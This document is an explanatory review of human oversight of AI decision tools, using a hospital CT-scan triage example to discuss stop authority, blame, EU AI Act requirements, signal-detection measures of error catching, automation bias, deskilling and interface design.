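An entry that reads "authority: can override" can leave out important details. The overseer first needs permission to stop the system. In the head-CT template, the radiologist may override a result or stop displaying the tool's output, but only senior staff may suspend the tool. Air traffic controllers and their supervisors may disable a malfunctioning system immediately. If at two in the morning the CT tool starts flagging every scan, the hospital needs someone on duty with permission to disable it immediately.

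The overseer also needs enough time. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (reported by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). Before buying a tool, a manager can calculate how much time oversight will take. If the tool flags forty scans per shift and a proper check of each takes three minutes, the rota must include two hours per shift for oversight.

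Being able to stop an automated system only helps if there is another way to do its work. According to Gaube and colleagues, many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. People with an automated insulin pump can suspend the automation and dose themselves. The hospital could return to reading scans in order of arrival, with emergency doctors marking the urgent cases. But if it has cut radiologist posts because the tool saves time, switching the tool off may be more dangerous than leaving a faulty one on.

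Finally, the organisation must not punish her for using her authority. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Blame can also encourage acceptance if she faces an inquiry for wrongly overruling the tool but not for wrongly accepting its output. A hospital could review samples of accepted and overruled results by the same standard, and count time spent on justified checks as work done.

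The person need not always have the last word. Laux describes how Airbus chose "hard automation", in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing chose "soft automation", which the pilot can override. Which is safer depends on whether the pilot or the system is more likely to be wrong in a given situation. The same applies to each of the hospital's controls. For example, letting one tired radiologist delete an alert may be riskier than letting her mark it as doubtful while a colleague checks it.

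### Who takes the blame

When an overseer has responsibility without matching authority, their main role may be to absorb blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology and those behind it. A radiologist with fifteen seconds per alert could easily end up in this position, since her name is on every report.

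Green argues that laws can create such positions on a large scale. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can answer any objection to a system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong. In one of Green's examples, a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, and blame fell on the police officers using the technology.

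He wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the justification. If there is no evidence that the oversight works, the agency should run experiments with people and the algorithm together. Before signing a contract for the CT tool, a public hospital would test whether radiologists catch the tool's errors.

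Laux sees much merit in this approach but doubts that it can work everywhere. Avoiding deaths and injuries is an uncontroversial benchmark, but it is much harder to prove that overseers protect fundamental rights well enough, because people disagree about what a fair decision is and a written justification may create an illusion of certainty. He also considers the evidence on overseers' biases less conclusive than Green implies. Some studies find that people follow algorithms too readily, and others find that they reject advice better than their own judgment, so he wants each system tested. This weakens Green's general claim about human ability but not his demand for local tests.

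A weak check is better than none if it does no harm, but Green argues that it often does. If a hospital would not have bought the tool without a radiologist to supervise it, her ineffective supervision has exposed patients to a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

### Designing for overseers who fail

Laux's own proposal starts from the assumption that overseers will fail because they lack competence or have bad incentives. Democracies make a similar assumption about officials, so they subject them to elections, courts and divided powers. People can trust such institutions partly because they do not rely on anyone's good character. Laux calls this approach institutionalised distrust and applies it to two groups of overseers. First-degree overseers, such as the radiologist, can influence a decision before the system's output becomes final. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and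 appeal boards, can only correct it afterwards.

His six principles translate fairly easily to a public hospital:

- It justifies its arrangement, preferably with tests of how overseers perform.
- It changes its outside auditors periodically, so that none depends on a vendor for repeat business.
- Groups make some decisions, which makes one person's bad motives less harmful.
- No single oversight body holds all the power.
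- Patients can complain, appeal and perhaps claim damages.
- The hospital publishes how its oversight works and how well.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years takes her knowledge of the tool with her. Groups can also amplify their members' errors, and Laux considers two people too few to gain much from pooling their judgements. He rates all the applicable principles as helpful against bad incentives, but he is less certain that they improve competence and expects rotation to reduce it. These ratings are based on theory, and nobody has tested the principles together.

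An obvious objection is that auditors have the same human limits as the people they audit. Laux partly meets it by suggesting several second-degree institutions of comparable technical skill that could check each other. This would be expensive, and a small hospital could hardly arrange it alone. His principles also invite a comparison of the tool's decisions with and without radiologists. If a hospital publishes test results showing that radiologists make the decisions slightly worse, someone will propose removing them. Laux does not want this comparison to decide the matter, because he holds that the essence of oversight is human control of technology, not performance alone. This will not persuade people who value oversight only for its results, and for a missed bleed the results do seem to matter most.

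### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, makes part of this division of labour a legal requirement. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment. It places duties on providers, who develop a system or have it developed and sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it in their work. The vendor of the CT tool is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer.

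Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions
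- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated suggestions too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

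Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report risks. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.

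Together the two articles cover permission to stop and, less clearly, the means to do so. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. Neither article requires the hospital to keep a manual fallback or protect a radiologist who overrules the tool. Laux, writing about the 2021 draft and its amendments, thought that reading a duty to test overseers' performance into the text would go too far, and the final Article 14 does not add one. Even if a vendor provides a good stop button and a hospital appoints a qualified radiologist, the arrangement could therefore still miss most errors.

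Guidance has so far done little to fill these gaps. The European Commission asked the EU's standards bodies in 2023 for standards that specify oversight measures and procedures. Medical device authorities published guidance in June 2025 on how the AI Act fits with the older Medical Device Regulation. Shojaei and colleagues compared the two laws in February 2026 and found that the older one only partly covers human oversight, and that hospitals still lacked clear guidance on oversight.

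They also have longer to prepare. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as the CT tool.

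## How overseers detect errors and why they miss them

A radiologist with a working stop button and the authority to use it will still press it only if she notices that something is wrong. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from harming people, but Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. It therefore helps to ask how many errors a particular overseer catches and how many correct results she changes by mistake.

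### Checking as signal detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory to describe how overseers detect errors. The theory grew out of wartime research on radar, where an operator had to tell a faint aircraft from random noise. For an overseer, the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output.

The theory uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrules. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she overrules. (A false alarm in this sense is the overseer's mistake. When the CT tool flags a healthy patient, that is the tool's mistake, and overruling it is a hit.) Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Psychologists therefore combine them into two other measures:

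- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Suppose every output makes the radiologist somewhat suspicious, and wrong outputs make her more suspicious on average. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between her average suspicion of wrong outputs and of correct ones, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 she cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, c, is how suspicious she must be before she overrules the tool. A positive c means she is reluctant to overrule it, and a negative c means she does so readily.

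### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

In this invented example, the tool labels 1,000 scans "bleeding" or "no bleeding" and gets 20 of them wrong. A radiologist checks them all, correcting 70% of the wrong labels (H = 0.70) and overturning 5% of the correct ones (F = 0.05). She therefore fixes 14 of the 20 errors but introduces 49 new ones among the 980 correct labels. With the six errors she missed, the total is 55, nearly three times as many as the tool made alone.

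Her sensitivity of about 2.17 means she is fairly good at telling wrong labels from correct ones, and her criterion of about 0.56 means she leans towards trusting the tool. The total still rises because there are 49 correct labels for every wrong one, so she has many more chances to change a correct label than to fix a wrong one.

Her work can still be worthwhile if the errors she removes are worse than those she adds. Because she removes 14 errors and adds 49, a missed error must do more than 3.5 times as much harm as a wrong override. That may well be true in radiology, but it might not be when a tutor checks an AI's grades. The ratio also depends on the tool. If the vendor improves it until it makes only two errors per 1,000 scans, and her H and F stay the same, a missed error must do about 36 times as much harm as a wrong override.

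These figures assume that each scan has only two possible labels, so overruling a wrong one always corrects it. They also assume that H and F are the same for every scan, that nobody catches the radiologist's mistakes later, and that her time doesn't matter. The calculation treats all wrong overrides as equally harmful, but if she overrules a correct "bleeding" label, she hides a bleed, which may be as bad as one the tool missed. A hospital should therefore do the calculation separately for flagged and cleared scans. The d′ and c values assume two bell curves of equal width, but the counts do not depend on this.

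### Changing sensitivity or changing the criterion

The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 outputs if the hospital changes the radiologist's criterion, her sensitivity or both. The second and fourth rows use the criterion that leaves the fewest errors.

| Radiologist | d′ | c | Errors corrected (of 20) | Correct labels overturned (of 980) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.17 | 0.56 | 14 | 49 | 55 |
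| Overrules only on strong evidence | 2.17 | 1.79 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Has better information | 3.10 | 0.56 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Both | 3.10 | 1.26 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

A stricter criterion alone reduces the total to 17 errors, only slightly fewer than the 20 with no radiologist, and she misses 15 of the tool's 20 errors. If missing an error were 49 times as bad as a wrong override, her best criterion would be zero, at which she would correct 17 errors and overturn 136 correct labels. The right criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, while higher sensitivity helps in both cases.

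Sensitivity rises when the overseer gets information that distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones. For a radiologist, this includes the whole scan, earlier scans, the patient's history and a list of the tool's typical mistakes. According to Gaube and colleagues, the obstacles are poorly designed interfaces, badly presented cues, too little time to see those cues, and insufficient attention, motivation or training.

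A radiologist's criterion, c, is how much evidence of an error she needs before she overrules the tool, and it changes with the hospital's rules and the consequences she faces. If the hospital requires a written report for every override, c goes up and she overrides less often. If it investigates every missed bleed but never a needless override, c goes down and she overrides more often. A manager who sees more overrides may think that oversight has improved, although the radiologist is no better at telling which outputs are wrong.

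Sterz and colleagues report that training overseers and showing them the system's confidence have had inconsistent effects. One possible reason is that a high confidence score makes people accept more outputs, including wrong ones. To tell whether overseers are detecting errors better or just accepting more outputs, a hospital needs cases with known correct answers, such as seeded errors (known mistakes placed among real outputs).

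### Long shifts, rare errors and too little time

Vigilance declines during long, uneventful watches. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in small steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge drew on such research in *Ironies of Automation*, writing that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Psychologists still disagree about the mechanism. Some think sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, while others think monotony lets the mind wander. Either would lower sensitivity, and short turns at the screen would help with both.

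Even alert people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a target object in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Later work by Wolfe's group attributed much of the effect to this shift in criterion. The shift is sensible if misses and false alarms are equally bad, as the second row of the table shows. It is dangerous for a radiologist, who may gradually start letting most of the tool's errors through without having decided to. This tendency will probably grow stronger as the tool improves.

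Under time pressure, a person examining a scan has less time to gather evidence, which lowers her sensitivity to errors. If she has to decide anyway, the tool's answer is the easiest to adopt, so her criterion for flagging an error also rises. The graders in the workshops held by Faas and colleagues had less than 15 seconds per answer, and telling them to be more careful would not have given them more evidence.

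### Automation bias

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A radiologist who accepts a false flag makes an error of commission, and one who misses a bleed because the tool did not flag it makes an error of omission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, gives the usual explanation from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, which is that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think through all they have. The bias may therefore lower sensitivity as well as make people more willing to accept the answer. Deference also increases as an output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education.

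Wrong suggestions from an AI can make overseers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The radiologists could evidently read most mammograms, so the wrong suggestions must have led them to disregard much of what they knew. However, the suggestions were simulated, and they were wrong far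 more often than a hospital would tolerate.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings from clinical practice that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Awareness of the problem may not be enough, although the EU's AI Act requires providers to make that awareness possible. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial with doctors who should have been aware of the problem, because all had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output.

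The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The two groups' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

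The averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the cases with faulty advice was about twice the average gap. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better with no advice. All of them had also been trained, and untrained doctors might have done worse. Still, a substantial problem remained after 20 hours of training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study from the same research programme, tested on-screen warnings and found that scores were 7.6 points higher with them.

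### When feedback does not correct the overseer

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether overseers learn to distrust a bad system after watching it fail. In two online experiments, people who reported working as doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the classification was meaningless. Each participant decided whether to give each patient the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

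In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of how the AI had labeled them. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and, on average, rated its effectiveness for them at 69.5. They gave it to only 56% of the other patients, even though their average rating for that group, 51, was almost exactly right.

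In the second experiment, the drug did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors should have rated it at zero, but gave it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

The doctors' choices help to explain this. To see that a drug is useless, doctors have to compare treated patients with untreated ones. But of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, the average doctor left only about three untreated in the first experiment and about six or seven in the second, so the doctors mostly saw patients take the drug and get better. The AI's label influenced which evidence they collected, so that evidence could do little to correct the label. A hospital could have the same problem if its radiologist examines flagged scans closely but only glances at the rest. She would find few of the bleeds that the tool missed, and the tool would seem better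 than it is.

It is less certain that AI was the cause. In an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public responded in much the same way to labels that did not explicitly come from an AI. In the first experiment, the doctors' attitudes to AI, and how reliable they thought this system was, had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. People may trust labels whatever their source. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that the task was very artificial. In practice, doctors know a patient's history, have more than two options, and can find out whether a system has been validated. But the experiment gave doctors immediate feedback on every decision, which a radiologist rarely gets.

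### Overruling without detecting

People also reject automated advice too often, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Medical Economics, an American magazine for doctors, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. An overseer with this aversion will overrule many outputs, which helps only if those outputs are wrong.

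The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment described here. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if the applicants they picked had done more sums or had repaid more.

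One group of professionals decided alone. A second group got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and Germans. A third got advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since participants followed the fair and generic AI equally often. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Participants' own gender or nationality preferences influenced their choices to the same extent in all three groups.

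The overseers did not closely follow either the fair AI system or the discriminatory one. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the discriminatory advice still influenced the results, which shows that people can absorb a system's bias even when they often disregard its advice. Overseers who follow a fair system and a discriminatory one equally often are not detecting discrimination.

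Perception explains this only in part. The overseers knew what the generic AI did, but the experiment paid them for picking applicants who performed well and offered nothing for fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, they lacked fitting intentions more than epistemic access. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends guidance on when to override the AI and monitoring of the decisions that people and AI produce together. Monitoring seems more important, because this kind of bias only becomes visible over many decisions.

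A hiring experiment at the University of Washington points more towards deference. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, four of whom were qualified and had equal credentials. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The two studies differ in participants, tasks and strength of bias, so it is hard to predict whether a given group of overseers will follow an AI too much or too little.

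### Losing the skill to check

In Bainbridge's account, operators lose practice once a machine does their work. They also lose track of what the plant is doing and have to work it out in a hurry when the automation fails. More reliable automation gives them less practice, so Bainbridge argued that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. A radiologist who lost skill would have a lower d′, because noticing that the tool has misread a scan takes much the same ability as reading the scan herself.

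The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect adenomas. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

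Medical Economics overstates the evidence when it treats such loss of skill among endoscopists as already documented. The study was observational, so other changes during those months could have contributed to the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies at the centres, with and without AI, almost doubled to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas even if their skills were intact. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, so it does not show directly that they became worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

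Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. A hospital could do the same by having radiologists read some scans without the tool. It is unclear how much unaided work would be enough. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, so if they did lose skill, that much practice did not prevent it.

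## Interfaces for understanding and appropriate reliance

Even a radiologist who has kept all her skill can judge only what the CT tool shows her. The vendor decides how much of the scan appears beside each flag, whether she sees the tool's answer before or after forming her own, and whether the screen includes a confidence score. These choices can help her reject wrong outputs, but some can also make her more likely to accept whatever the tool outputs.

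### Understanding, trust and reliance

Understanding is what the overseer knows about the tool, for example that calcium deposits cause it to make errors. Trust is her attitude towards it, roughly the expectation that it will get this scan right. Reliance is what she does with its output. The three often don't match. A radiologist with fifteen seconds per alert may rely on a tool she distrusts, and another who trusts it completely may still read every scan because the hospital requires it. Counting the outputs people accept and reject therefore measures reliance better than a questionnaire about trust.

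Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that she rejects. In signal detection terms, over-reliance is one minus the hit rate (1 − H), and under-reliance is the false-alarm rate (F). The radiologist who corrected 14 of 20 wrong labels and overturned 49 of 980 correct ones has an over-reliance of 30% and an under-reliance of 5%. Her overall acceptance rate of 93.7% is much less informative. A colleague who rejected 63 of the 1,000 outputs at random would have the same rate but would accept about 19 of the 20 errors.

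A radiologist who agrees with a wrong AI output isn't always relying on it, since she might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can test for reliance by recording her answer before she sees the output and counting how often she changes it afterward.

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives the standard account of how trust should work. They distinguish misuse, in which people rely on automation when they shouldn't, from disuse, in which they reject what it can do. They argue that trust guides reliance when people can't fully understand a complex system or foresee every situation. The designer's aim is therefore trust that matches the system's real ability, which may mean less trust than people have now. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe this as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness.

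Trust should match ability in specific cases as well as overall. Lee and See also ask whether trust changes as much as ability does, and whether people trust each function separately and adjust that trust as conditions change. A radiologist might reasonably trust the tool a great deal for large fresh bleeds, much less for scans taken after surgery, and less again in the week after a software update.

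### Showing evidence and known limits

The simplest design shows the overseer what she needs to check the output herself, such as the full scan and any earlier ones. She then needs little trust in the tool, because she can see whether the spot looks like blood.

A clinician caught an error in this way during a trial that Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) describe in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The AI system had stated that the patient had a fever. The written case gave a temperature of 99.6 °F, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines a fever as 100.4 °F or above. The clinician objected, and the system withdrew the claim.

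Evidence can mislead if the tool selects it. A radiologist who sees only the marked slice can confirm that the mark covers something bright, but she can't see a bleed three slices down. Evidence also takes time to read, so a busy overseer may give a long extract from the patient's record no more attention than a flag with no evidence attached.

An overseer can use a list of a system's known limits to decide which outputs to check more carefully. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes "knowledge limits" among its four principles for explainable AI, which Nobles (2025) summarises in *Human Factors Engineering in Explainable AI*. This principle requires a system to signal when it is working outside the conditions it was designed for or lacks sufficient confidence in its output. (The other three require a system to give reasons, in a form its audience can understand, that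 accurately reflect how it reached the output.) For example, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told doctors that an AI for classifying heart sounds was trained on recordings of people aged 0 to 21. A doctor who knows this has good reason to discount its classification of a seventy-year-old's heart sounds.

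Listing a tool's limits on its start-up page does little good by the hundredth scan, and a general warning under every output does not help users decide which outputs to check. A warning triggered by the individual scan would be better, but it will not appear if the tool misclassifies a post-surgical scan as an ordinary one.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the overseer reasons for an output, such as a highlighted region or a paragraph of argument. It should let her notice bad reasoning and reject the conclusion. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning that this might not happen in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews and answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People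 with explanations were more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose.

Later research has not resolved the concern. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Nobles cites Ehsan and Riedl's term "explainability pitfalls" for harm that explanations cause without anyone intending to deceive.

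Language models can write fluent explanations for anything, so the kind of explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a "chain of thought" that led step by step to one diagnosis.

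Radiologists given a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored highest, 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone and 7.2 points above those given the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't support this very well. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. With the bare diagnosis, they followed 25.0% of the wrong ones when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6% when it was not. Over-reliance was therefore about the same or slightly higher with the reasoning, and the gain probably came from cases where the model was right.

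Part of the gain came from better advice, because the model got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without it. The step-by-step format still performed better after a statistical analysis controlled for correctness. It had no significant effect among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this comparison excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most.

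Doctors use ranked lists to avoid fixing on one idea too early, yet radiologists shown such a list followed a wrong top entry 63.3% of the time when its explanation was correct and 80.0% when it was not. The model made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases, so a few hard cases could account for much of this result. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that showing alternatives makes people consider them.

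### Checking whether stated confidence is calibrated

A confidence value is a number, such as 95%, that a tool attaches to a single output. It should let the overseer spend her time where errors are most likely. This requires the values to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the outputs marked 95% are right.

Suppose the hospital tests its tool on 400 old flags with known correct readings and groups them by the tool's stated confidence. The numbers are invented.

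| Stated confidence | Flags | Right flags expected | Right flags found | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 170 | 85% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 62 | 62% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 58 | 58% |

The stated values imply 330 correct flags, but the hospital finds 290. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size, is (200 × 10 + 100 × 18 + 100 × 2) / 400 = 10 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the gap in the bottom row, since a share based on 100 flags is uncertain by about ten points either way. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in the other two rows.

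A radiologist who believes the displayed "95%" expects one in 20 flags to be wrong, but three will be. The vendor could correct the display to 85%, but she still wouldn't know which three were wrong. Calibration alone doesn't help her much, because a tool that marked every flag 72.5% would be perfectly calibrated on this sample without showing her which flags to check.

A tool with good average accuracy can also perform poorly for a subgroup. If 20 of the flags in the top row came from patients who had had surgery, and only ten of those were right, the tool was right for 50% of these patients and 89% of the others. In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, graders suggested showing average certainty for each type of exercise. This would have the same weakness unless someone checked the averages against correct answers.

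People may also misinterpret a calibrated probability. A probability of 70% based on thousands of similar patients looks the same on screen as one based on twelve. The University of California, San Francisco lists a trial designed to test whether adding a 95% confidence interval helps. The design includes deliberately misleading predictions in half of each participant's cases.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

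Qazi's team tested a more elaborate confidence display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the team's earlier trial, doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations were faulty for all 72 doctors. The display combined an "anchoring cue", a line at the top of the panel that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, with a coloured light for each recommendation. The control group saw neither.

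According to the trial's registration, the researchers planned to set the light by having three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the mean rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. The usual safety warning would stay on the screen even when the light was green.

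The doctors who saw the cues had a 7.6-point advantage (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is a good result for something so easy to add. But this figure averages over sound and faulty advice, so it doesn't measure over-reliance or under-reliance separately. A doctor who becomes more suspicious of all advice will probably score better when half of the recommendations are wrong, but might do worse in a hospital where 2% are wrong.

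The errors may also have been unusually easy for the light to detect, because the researchers had inserted them. Other models can probably detect an inserted error more easily than a mistake that all the models tend to make. The two cues also appeared together, so the result doesn't show whether the accuracy figure had any effect.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also change when the overseer sees the tool's answer. If she sees it before forming her own judgment, she may look mainly for signs that it is right. Cognitive forcing makes her think before she accepts advice. Its simplest form hides the tool's answer until she has recorded her own. She can then compare the two and look again if they differ.

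*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known support for the idea that interfaces can reduce over-reliance on AI by prompting people to think before they accept its advice. In an online experiment, participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice, or click to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

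People who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can become anchored to it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. Requiring people to answer first could therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance, and a study that counts only the AI errors people accept would miss this.

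Schlicker and colleagues tested forcing in a harder situation, with an AI that became less accurate over time. Their 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was then right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first, while the other half classified each sound before seeing it and could then revise their answer.

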